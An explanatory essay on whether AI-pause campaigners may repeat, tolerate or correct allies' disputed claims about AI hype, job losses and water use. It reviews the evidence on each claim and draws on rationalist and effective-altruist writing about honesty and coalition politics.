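# Honesty and coalition in the campaign to pause AI: whether to repeat or tolerate allies' claims one believes are false

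## What an advocate can do with an ally's false claim

Since 2023 a small international movement has campaigned to halt development of the most capable AI systems. Most of its members fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many more people oppose AI on other grounds, some of which seem false to the movement's members, such as the claims that AI is mere hype, that it has already caused mass unemployment, and that it is draining the water supply. Supporters of a pause disagree about whether a campaigner may repeat such a claim, let it pass, or share a stage with someone who makes it. No prominent AI safety organisation openly recommends lying, so the disagreement is mostly about silence, framing and shared platforms.

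In *Conflicted on AI Politics* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who blogs as jefftk, wrote that he often found other people's objections to AI weak, although he had quit his job to work on one of the AI dangers that worried him most: engineered pandemics, surveillance states that no longer need willing human officials, and critical systems gradually handed to AI without effective safeguards. He thought critics massively overstated AI's energy and water use, and that more solar power and desalination could meet the demand. He thought people who complained that AI was unreliable were comparing its typical judgement with human judgement at its best. He also argued that technology had so far led to more artists than ever, and he expected the time people spend on art to keep rising.

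He was troubled that he and these critics wanted to push the same lever, "AI: faster or slower", in the same direction. Successful political movements, he wrote, generally have to accept people with very different values. But he also thinks that a habit of dwelling on the downsides of housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops has kept people from building and done real harm. For the time being, he planned to keep objecting to arguments that seemed wrong, while trying harder to stress points of agreement and be less adversarial. This compromise changed only how he objected, and he did not claim that it settled the matter.

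### The parties

PauseAI, the best-known group of pause advocates, describes itself as a citizens' movement, a federation of local groups and national chapters that wants to stop work on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist (PauseAI 2026). It says it is not against technology. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and in 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of that group's leaders. According to the email reproduced in the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, the complaint was about attacks on people's character, not allies' claims about water or jobs. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, catalogued the smaller groups that have grown up around these two and called them badly underfunded. When Pause AI UK marched through London in November 2026, the marchers interviewed for Yeni Şafak's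 *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked mainly about extinction and loss of control.

Many of the campaign's people and much of its money come from two overlapping communities. Rationalists gather around LessWrong and care about holding accurate beliefs, including about AI risk. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to do the most good they can. Kaufman posted his piece on both communities' forums. Readers of either forum are likely to object to a bad argument for a conclusion they share, which is less common in politics. This partly explains why the question of what to do about allies' false claims bothers them so much.

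The allies are a varied group. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a declaration of 33 AI principles for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The declaration's supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it.

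Environmentalists have joined the coalition through their opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that, with climate policy stalled, the climate movement has found new energy in local fights against them. The coalition also includes critics of big tech, such as the British campaign Pull the Plug, whose charges range from copyright theft to "massive damage to the environment". In Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on the march that Pull the Plug and PauseAI jointly organised in February 2026, illustrators complain that AI scrapes their work and then replaces them.

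Sometimes one ally makes all three disputed claims at once. *Down With Data Centers*, published in Common Dreams, accuses the "tech bros" of pushing AI hype, describes the whole project as resting on a promise of mass layoffs, and says data centres are "gorging in absurd amounts of water". A pause advocate can end up alongside such allies without seeking them out. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for a protest on 20 October 2026 included the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United and Humans in Control, the group that Gates founded.

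### From repeating the claim to correcting it

The claim that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water is a good example because its history is fairly clear. In September 2024 the Washington Post published figures from Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, that put the water use of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 519 millilitres for a 100-word email. Fortune was still repeating the number in February 2025. Ren had earlier estimated that the older GPT-3 used a bottle for every 10 to 50 prompts.

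Headlines and short videos left out the conditions, which were that the figure applied to one particular model producing a hundred words, and that it included water consumed at power plants far from the data centre. Masley argues in *I might have found the specific way* that the figure is 50 to 250 times too high. He had to reconstruct how Ren arrived at it, since Ren never published the method, but he also points out that the energy figure behind it would mean a single prompt occupied a whole server for 50 seconds. He found the claim in Newsweek as late as February 2026, and even the fact-checking site Snopes had repeated it.

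Suppose a pause advocate has read Masley and believes him, and a friendly campaigner against data centres keeps repeating the bottle claim in his speeches. Her options follow, starting with the one that involves her most in the falsehood.

1. She can assert the claim. The bottle goes into her own leaflet, as a fact.
2. She can share it, by reposting his video without comment. She has not said the sentence herself, but her followers will take the repost as a recommendation, and more people now believe in the bottle. "Campaigners say that each prompt uses a bottle" does the same work in a press release.
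3. She can ask "what if you are right?" and argue from his premises: if a prompt really costs a bottle, imagine what the systems now in planning will cost, and ask whether anyone should build them. All she asserts is a conditional. This is ordinary practice in debate, and it is clean as long as he knows that she doubts the "if". Should she let him think that she agrees, it is hard to tell apart from sharing.
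4. She can choose, among the arguments she believes, the ones that move the audience. In a dry county she leaves extinction for later and talks about what the proposed data centre would draw from the local supply, having checked the figure. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* gives spokespeople advice of this kind: they should not lead with science fiction, and should start from what people already see, such as AI replacing customer service jobs. Every sentence is true. The awkward case is the true sentence that works because of a false belief already in the room. "Data centres use water to cool their chips" is harmless in a textbook. Said to people who have just watched the bottle video, it sounds like confirmation.
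5. She can give him a platform, inviting him to speak at her rally when she knows that the bottle is in his speech. Her share of the responsibility depends a good deal on whether the audience understands that each speaker speaks for himself.
6. She can stay silent. He mentions the bottle on a panel, she is sitting next to him, and the moderator moves on. On a panel of two, silence will look like assent; in a crowd of five hundred it means almost nothing. And if the moderator turns to her and asks whether it is true, silence is no longer on offer, and a vague answer comes close to sharing the claim.
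7. She can march with him while stating her own view. His placard has a bottle on it and hers has a warning about extinction.
8. She can correct him, by sending him Masley's article before the rally or by contradicting him from the stage. These are very different things to do to a person, though both count as correction. Kaufman's habit of objecting to arguments that seem wrong to him belongs here.

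The options are ordered roughly by how far the advocate makes the claim her own, which is a poor guide to how much damage follows. Giving an ally a platform in front of ten thousand people may do more to spread the claim about the bottle than a repost that forty people see.

PauseAI's published rules cover the top of this list and leave the lower part fairly open. Its *Communication Strategy* undertakes not to promote "vague or unverified information", which excludes both the leaflet and the repost. It also rejects "tactical self-censorship", by which it means organisations hiding how worried they are or which policies they think necessary. An advocate who follows that rule must admit that she fears extinction, but she can decide for herself whether to interrupt an ally who is wrong about water. PauseAI also lists "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" among its values. This supports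 the joint march less than it appears to, because the risks it names are existential risk, cybersecurity hazards and harm to democracy, all of which PauseAI thinks real. It is easier to welcome people who worry about a different real danger than people who worry about an imaginary one.

### How each claim bears on the case for a pause

The argument from existential risk is roughly this. AI systems are already powerful and are improving fast. If that continues, somebody may well build systems that outmatch people, perhaps within a decade. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably act as people want. So governments should stop the work until somebody learns how. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, ten statements that every chapter must adopt, includes each of these premises.

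The claim that AI is mere hype contradicts a basic premise of the case for a pause. If the technology amounts to little, the bubble will burst without an international treaty, and the money for enforcing one would be better spent elsewhere. PauseAI explicitly rejects the claim, insisting that AI is "not just a speculative bubble". An advocate who repeats it to please a sceptical audience is therefore arguing against her own position, and opponents can rebut her simply by quoting her.

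"Hype" can mean several things, though, and only some of them do this damage. Companies may be overselling today's products, and investors may be overpaying for them, while the technology keeps getting more dangerous. Share prices collapsed in 2000, but the internet kept growing. The Common Dreams organisers say that tech bosses push hype to look too big to fail, but the same piece warns of automated killer robots, so they can hardly believe that the technology does nothing. The advocate would do well to find out what her ally means by "hype" before she decides that their claims conflict.

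The job-loss argument overlaps with the case for a pause, since both depend on AI being capable and becoming more so. A system that could do most people's work would be close to the one pause advocates fear. Kaufman, who dismisses the water objection, counts employment among the reasonable ones. He expects AI to create jobs at first, much as the railways increased the demand for horses, and later, possibly quite soon, to make people as redundant as horses became. On that view, AI threatens mass unemployment but has not yet caused it. Slogans easily blur this difference. The organisers of the *Unplug AI Week of Action*, held in New York in September 2026, wrote that "AI is eliminating jobs", which a listener can take either way. PauseAI holds that job displacement is already a real harm and that faster progress makes it worse.

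The overlap is only partial, because unemployment has other remedies. A government could tax the AI companies, pay the people who lost their jobs, and let the laboratories carry on. Claiming too much too early is also risky. Someone who hears that AI has already destroyed the labour market, but sees most people still at work, may conclude that AI is weaker than its critics fear. That would hurt the existential argument as well as the one about jobs.

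The argument that AI could cause extinction does not depend on whether AI harms the environment. Whether a prompt uses a bottle of water or a few drops has no bearing on whether a superhuman system would obey anyone. PauseAI's ten positions do not mention water or energy. An advocate who repeats the bottle claim may be lying, but doing so does not contradict her own case, whereas calling AI mere hype would.

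The drawback of independence is that a government can satisfy the environmental ally and leave the pause advocate with nothing. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* covers a campaign by more than 100 organisations in 15 countries for a moratorium on large new data centres until governments have stronger planning, regulatory and environmental frameworks. The British government already asks developers to pay for their own energy and meet strict environmental standards, while planning for another six gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of the decade. If the standards worked, the campaigners might reasonably end their campaign, and AI companies would keep training larger models on cleaner power.

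The bottle claim is also slightly embarrassing for PauseAI in particular. Masley notes that one of the most popular videos about it ends by telling viewers not to use ChatGPT for this reason. PauseAI tells its members that using AI is fine, and it uses AI models to translate its website.

### Dishonest, unwise, unfair

People who argue about these acts often mean different things by "wrong". Some mean that the act is dishonest, others that it will backfire, and others that it treats somebody badly. An act can be wrong in one of these senses and not in the others.

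An advocate is dishonest if she tries to make people believe something she thinks is false. An ally who repeats the bottle claim to a crowd because he read it in a newspaper is mistaken but not lying. If she repeats it after reading Masley, she is lying. She is also dishonest if she chooses the literally true sentence about cooling chips because she expects the audience to take it to mean the bottle claim.

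Whether the act is unwise depends on its effects on the campaign and the world. PauseAI gives a reason of this kind for its rule against rumours, which is that it cannot risk losing credibility. Proof that rumours do a movement no harm would remove that reason, though PauseAI also lists honesty as a value in its own right. Kaufman's unease is also mostly about consequences, and it extends beyond AI. He was reluctant to strengthen a way of arguing that he thought had already done harm in housing and nuclear power, though nobody had asked him to say anything false.

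Leaving an ally's false claim uncorrected can be unfair to both the listener and the ally. A councillor who relies on the bottle claim when voting on a planning application is using information the advocate knows is bad. The ally may repeat the claim in a debate with an industry spokesman who has Masley's numbers ready. Correcting the claim can also be unfair. A volunteer who trusted the Washington Post does not deserve to be humiliated from the stage when the advocate could have emailed him the night before.

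The leaflet with the bottle in it might win votes, but it would still be a lie. Contradicting the ally at his own rally would be honest but might break up the coalition. The joint march need not involve deceiving anyone, but the ally may feel used when he learns what the advocate thinks of his cause. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter worried that making opposition to extinction the dividing line would alienate potential allies who fear mass job loss or surveillance instead. That concern is about whether the policy is wise, so it doesn't address the objection that an advocate is deceiving people. Accusing an advocate of lying also doesn't answer her if she only proposes to sit quietly through the panel.

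## How far the three disputed claims are true

The disputed claims about hype, jobs and water each have several versions, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. An advocate who thinks an ally is wrong about one of these subjects may find, on checking, that he is partly right.

### Hype

A person who calls AI "hype" may mean that the systems are useless, that investors are overpaying for AI companies, or that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

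*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, is the best-known academic support for the claim that AI is useless. It argues that language models string together likely words without any grasp of meaning. Masley thinks its original criticisms no longer apply to current models, and test results supported him well before 2026. In 2023 researchers built GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so hard that people with doctorates in the subject, or working towards one, averaged 65%. GPT-4 scored 39%. Thirteen months later OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 88% on the most carefully vetted part of the test. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a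 gold-medal score.

Exam questions are tidier than most work, so high marks don't prove that a model can do a job. But in 2026, as Masley mentions, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos, because of their computer security abilities. The order suggests that these models were not useless.

Some narrower complaints are plausible. Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, quoted the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who said in October 2025 that managers were under pressure to do something with AI but that few people were doing anything very creative with it. Allies may be right that many firms have bought AI tools and got little from them. They may also be right that present methods will stall before producing anything that outmatches people. Masley, who worries about advanced AI himself,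 doesn't feel equipped to judge whether present methods will stall. That prediction is the version of the hype claim that matters most to the case for a pause, and it is an open question.

Investors may well be overpaying. In October 2026 spending on data-centre construction in the United States reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Nobody knows whether the companies that use the buildings will earn that back. A pause advocate can agree with an ally about this, because overpriced shares don't make the technology safe. If five companies build equally powerful systems and undercut one another until none of them makes money, their shareholders will lose a fortune and the systems will be just as dangerous. A crash would help her somewhat, because laboratories short of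 cash would train large models more slowly, but the models they had already trained would still exist.

The suspicion that extinction talk is marketing has some basis. Acemoglu also noted that AI developers gain by presenting their technology as transformative, since this encourages companies to pay for more computing infrastructure, and warnings of extinction present it that way. But the theory poorly explains the behavior of many of the people involved. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Pause advocates want governments to stop the product, which is hard to explain as an attempt to sell it. Some people with a great deal to sell also play down AI's effects. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". *The Early Impacts of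 AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes his remark beside the opposite warnings.

An executive's motives can't settle whether people could control a system more capable than they are, because even a cynical executive could be right about the danger. But people who worry about AI exaggerate too. Masley writes that in many AI-risk circles he would win approval by sounding more confident than he is.

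### Jobs

If AI had already caused mass unemployment, national statistics would show it. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. An ally could cite that loss as evidence of mass unemployment. But the unemployment rate was 4.0%, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, and no major industry had a significant change in employment, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026).

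The low rate makes the labour market look a little healthier than it is, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reported that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in a month and by about a million in a year. If AI were driving discouraged people out of the labour force, the number of people outside it who still wanted a job would probably be growing, but it fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. Economists suggested that the labour force shrank because of retirements and tighter immigration.

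Hiring had recovered over the year as a whole. Employers added about 86,000 jobs a month up to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, when uncertainty about trade policy held companies back. Hindustan Times credited the AI data-centre boom with part of the growth in factory and construction work.

The evidence that AI has already hurt people concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarised the August 2026 revision of their study "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which uses records from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by exposure, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same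 age group in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% compares how employment of young workers changed in exposed occupations and in others, and is not the share who lost their jobs. For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by June 2026, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer people, and little came from dismissals. The group is also small, since workers aged 22 to 25 in all occupations made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll sample in November 2022.

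Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and when they account for remote work and for exposure to higher interest rates. It is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, which high interest rates alone would not predict. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other forces probably explain the earlier part.

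Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at UCLA, looked for the effect in the government's monthly household survey. In September 2026 they published the first estimates for that summer's graduates. They examined unemployment in June, July and August among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and the rate had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase over earlier summers. When they compared occupations, they found some sign that unemployment was related to how easily people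 could do the work remotely.

Both studies could be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people working in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu counted graduates with no work at all. A graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 but now works at a hotel reception desk lowers the first count without raising the second. The lack of a significant rise also doesn't rule out a small one, because a household survey includes few recent graduates.

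Other evidence weighs against AI as the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the firms that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, since firms that are growing anyway have more money to spend on AI.

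Layoff announcements are also a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) argues that employers in other sectors used the story of AI destroying jobs to justify cuts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose politics are far from the Roosevelt Institute's, has called AI a scapegoat for downsizing.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment later. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI might displace 6 to 7% of workers, probably only temporarily. Sam Altman of OpenAI has admitted that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred, which is a reason to be more skeptical of the next predicted date. But the three economists NPR interviewed, who disagree about how much AI affects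 jobs today, all signed a letter in July 2026 warning of a very large economic transformation.

Many pause advocates expect large job losses eventually, as Kaufman does, so they disagree with an ally's warnings about jobs only when the ally says the losses have already happened.

### Water and electricity

The best figure for one prompt comes from Google, which has an interest in a low one. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The water figure can be calculated from the electricity. About 0.02 of the 0.24 watt-hours went on cooling and other overheads, which leaves 0.22 for the computers. Google's data centres evaporate about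 1.15 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the computers use, which gives a quarter of a millilitre per prompt. Rounding accounts for the difference from 0.26.

Someone who sends 20 such prompts a day, or 7,300 a year, uses about 1.9 litres of water a year. At the viral bottle claim's figure of 519 millilitres per prompt, the total would be nearly 3,800 litres.

Google left several things out of the 0.26 millilitres, and an ally could reasonably raise any of them.

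- Power stations also evaporate water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, put this at about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for American data centres in 2023. At that rate a prompt costs another 1.1 millilitres, and the year's total rises to about ten litres.
- Google did not count training. Microsoft's data centre used 700,000 litres in training the much older GPT-3, according to Fortune. That is as much as 2.7 billion prompts at Google's rate. Newer models take far more computing to train.
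- The median describes a typical text question. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small number of heavy prompts pull the average up, so a person who sets a model to work on a program for hours will use much more than this.
- Phones, laptops and the networks outside Google's control are missing as well.

Altman gave a figure of 0.3 millilitres for ChatGPT without explaining how he got it. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about 300 words, from a peer-reviewed assessment of its model's whole life cycle. That is more than 170 times Google's figure but still less than a tenth of the bottle. At that rate, the 20-a-day user would use about 330 litres a year.

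Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt needs a similar qualification, because it includes credit for clean electricity the company buys elsewhere. Based on the average mix of the grids that supply its data centres, the electricity would account for about 0.08 grams, which is also tiny.

Each prompt uses little electricity, but people send billions of them, so the total matters more than the amount per prompt. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030, just under 3%. The share is larger in the United States, where Berkeley Lab estimated that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, banking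 and video, but AI drives much of the expected growth. Google cut the electricity used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 in a year, but the company's total use kept rising.

Data centres are growing quickly, but their water use looks much smaller at national scale, and they are not draining the country. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres evaporated about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them evaporated about 800 billion more. Irrigation on American farms consumed about 277 billion litres a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. At that rate, a year of data-centre cooling used about as much water as six hours of irrigation, or three days with the power stations included.

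### The error in *Empire of AI*

A misprinted unit produced the most prominent false water figure after the bottle. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a district near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 or so residents combined. Masley challenged the number in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, and WIRED (2025) reported that Hao had acknowledged a substantial error and thanked him.

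Hao (2025) explained that she had taken the district's water use from a Chilean government document that gave the figures in litres when they were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Dividing the uncorrected figure by the number of residents would have exposed the mistake, since it implied that each person used about 160 millilitres a day, less than a glass, for all purposes. Hao accepted that she should have checked whether the number made sense, took full responsibility, and sent her publisher a new sentence.

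Hao now writes that the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos. She compares 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre with 5.10 billion for the residents, a ratio of 1.045. Masley puts the ratio at about 0.22 because he estimates what the site would actually use, while Hao uses the most that Google would have had permission to draw. She argues that any lower figure for a building that doesn't exist yet would be guesswork, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in the Spanish region of Aragon, where it sought 48% more for three data centres. Both methods are defensible if the writer tells readers which one they are getting.

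Hao also corrected her statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027, a projection by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. She changed the verb to "use", because the researchers were estimating withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and return warmer. Their estimate of consumption, the water that evaporates, was only about a tenth as large. An ally who quotes the paper's withdrawal figure as consumption therefore overstates consumption about tenfold.

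### Harms that stand up better

Even on the corrected figures, one building in Cerrillos might have needed as much water as a town, from a source the town depended on. Such cases don't show up in national averages, and the best-supported environmental complaints about AI are mostly local.

The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in 2024. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them for months without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. Gas turbines emit formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The nearby neighbourhoods, including the mostly Black community of Boxtown, already had heavy industrial pollution.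 In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The city commissioned tests that found no dangerous levels of pollution, but the law centre objected that they hadn't measured ozone. How much the turbines harmed anyone's health is still disputed.

The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills also has some basis. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough power stations to meet peak demand. The price in its auction for 2025–26 rose about ninefold, and the official who monitors the market attributed $9.3 billion, nearly two-thirds of the cost, to data centres. Utilities pass that cost on to households. But economists at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown most since 2019 had generally seen smaller price rises, because the fixed cost of the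 wires was spread over more electricity use. The claim is therefore well supported for the PJM region in those years but doubtful as a general rule.

Some data centre operators have also behaved badly. Ars Technica's *Data center guzzled 30 million gallons of water and nobody noticed* (2026) describes a data centre that used the water for months without initially paying for it. Other famous cases are weaker than their headlines suggest. Masley notes that one of the most influential stories about a data centre and dry taps was about the building's construction, not the water it uses in operation.

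### What an informed advocate would have to call false

A pause advocate who has looked at the evidence has to regard an ally as mistaken if he says that today's AI systems are useless, that AI has already caused mass unemployment, that every prompt uses a bottle of water, or that data centres are draining the national water supply. She also has to reject the claim that fear of extinction is merely marketing, if only because she has that fear herself and has no commercial interest in spreading it.

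The rest of the claims are harder to dismiss. Economists still disagree about how much of the gap among young workers AI has caused, and whether mass unemployment will follow. It is unclear whether the AI companies are worth what investors have paid. Data centres could use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, and whether that is a "disaster" depends on how the electricity is generated and how one ranks data centres against other uses. An advocate who corrects an ally on any of these points as though it were settled would be overstating her own case.

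Many slogans fall between the two groups. "AI is eliminating jobs", from the organisers of the New York week of action, is defensible if it refers to entry-level programming and customer service, where employment of young workers has fallen substantially, but false if it refers to the whole workforce. The Common Dreams line about data centres gorging on absurd amounts of water is harder to assess, since no measurement can refute "absurd". A listener in Cerrillos might reasonably agree with it, but anyone who takes it as a statement about the whole country will believe something false.

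## The honesty norms that rationalists and effective altruists start from

An advocate who has decided that an ally's figure is wrong still has to decide what honesty requires. Rationalists and effective altruists have unusually explicit answers, because their best-known writers began arguing about the question in 2007, sixteen years before PauseAI existed. The early texts concern online arguments, promises between friends, and what to tell a Nazi who asks whether there are Jews in the attic. Their norms only partly apply to a rally with six organisations on the poster, a situation the writers weren't considering.

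### Arguments as soldiers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, complained in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it, and criticising one feels like stabbing their own troops in the back. His explanation was that people evolved when politics could get a person killed, so being on the losing side mattered more than being wrong. He wrote that even people who weigh evidence fairly at work stop doing so when the subject turns political.

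Of the early texts, this one bears most directly on an ally's bad argument. The bottle claim supports the pause advocate's side, so if Yudkowsky is right, she will feel disloyal for noticing that it is false. But he was mainly advising people on how to teach clear thinking, and he recommended keeping current politics out of the examples. He would want her to judge the bottle claim fairly, but he doesn't discuss whether she should say at a rally that it is false.

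Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, defended logical debate in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He was answering commentators who had concluded from Brexit and Donald Trump's election that facts don't persuade people, and some on the left who wanted more rhetoric and emotional appeal. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, he wrote that narrative, rhetoric and violence work about equally well for anybody, whereas debate is stronger for the side that is right, because that side can produce better evidence and more experts. He admitted that this holds in ideal conditions, which may never occur.

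The bottle claim is a bad weapon by Alexander's standard. A catchy video works as well for a false claim as for a true one, and AI companies can afford better videos. If the dispute turns to evidence, Google has the advantage because it has measured its water use, and the campaigner loses an argument to a company she thinks is wrong about something far more important. Some pause supporters reply that mass politics needs different norms from a seminar.

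Alexander had heard a version of that reply before. His essay *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, released as a recording by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), responds to a critic he calls Andrew Cord. Cord found it darkly amusing that rationalists say rationality is about winning, keep losing, and won't change their tactics. He compared rhetorical tricks to bullets, which are neutral, and wanted his own side to use them as well as it could. Alexander defends his position with a kind of social contract. He argues that everyone will sometimes have a chance to cheat unpunished, so people need an agreement not to take it, and that communities that keep the agreement slowly grow.

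Alfour (2023) objected in *For Civilization and Against Niceness* that Alexander had conflated keeping the rules of civilisation with being pleasant. The distinction is useful to an advocate on stage, who breaks no rule by correcting an ally's mistake, however unpleasant that is, but may break one by smiling and letting the mistake pass.

### Why someone who counts consequences might want a rule

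Many effective altruists are consequentialists, people who judge an act by its results. Consequentialists have found reasons not to deceive people for the greater good, but Benjamin Ross Hoffman opens *Taking integrity literally* by observing that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend it. The case for a pause is a very strong example. If a pause might save eight billion lives, and the bottle claim would win votes for it, the harm of a falsehood about water looks trivial.

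One reason for these norms is that advocates are poor judges of when to make exceptions for themselves. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky described human beings as running on "corrupted hardware". Evolution made people seek power while sincerely believing that they seek it for everyone's good, so the feeling that cheating would benefit the tribe is weak evidence that it would. He proposed an odd-sounding rule: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when cheating would benefit the tribe. He avoided the milder wording, "even when it seems to benefit the tribe", because a person with this bias will insist that in his case cheating really would benefit the tribe.

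A rule against lying can beat case-by-case judgement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an advocate meets 100 occasions on which a lie looks worthwhile to her, but it really would be worthwhile on only 10 of them, and she can't tell which. A good lie gains the cause 5 points and a bad one loses it 2. If she follows her judgement every time, she gains 50 points and loses 180, so she would do 130 points better by never lying. Her judgement would beat the rule only if more than two in seven of the lies she thought worthwhile really were.

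Yudkowsky doesn't think the rule holds for every possible mind. He would not impose it on a well-designed AI that estimated consequences accurately. He also imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm their selfish acts do to others. They would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

The corrupted hardware argument supports a rule against lying better than a rule of always correcting allies, because it depends on knowing which way one's judgment is biased. The direction is fairly obvious when people lie for their own campaign, since they gain the applause, the new members and the influence. It is much less obvious when they are deciding whether to correct an ally's mistake. A shy advocate will find reasons to keep quiet, but someone who has spent years on LessWrong, where pointing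 out errors wins approval, may find reasons to speak.

A LessWrong contributor who supports a pause has described noticing this sort of bias in himself. He thought there was a more than 60% chance that nobody would make advanced AI safe without a pause of at least six years, and he had argued that even someone who put the chance at 15% should want everyone to stop and think. Others pointed out that his imaginary opponent differed from him in only that one belief, when a person who believed 15% would probably disagree with him about much else. He called this an honest mistake. He was harder on himself for assuming that anyone who half agreed with him would obviously join his coalition for a global halt of ten years or more. He thought this reflected a wish to live in a world where his coalition had more power, and was a bit of an attempt to make other people believe in that world.

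He still favours a long pause, and he concedes that coalitions often win because people believe in them more strongly than the evidence warrants. One confession can't show how common the error is, but he knew the norms and still made the same mistake more than once before he learned from it. The falsehood was about how many people agreed with him rather than about AI, and the level of support is probably the easiest thing for a campaigner to get wrong.

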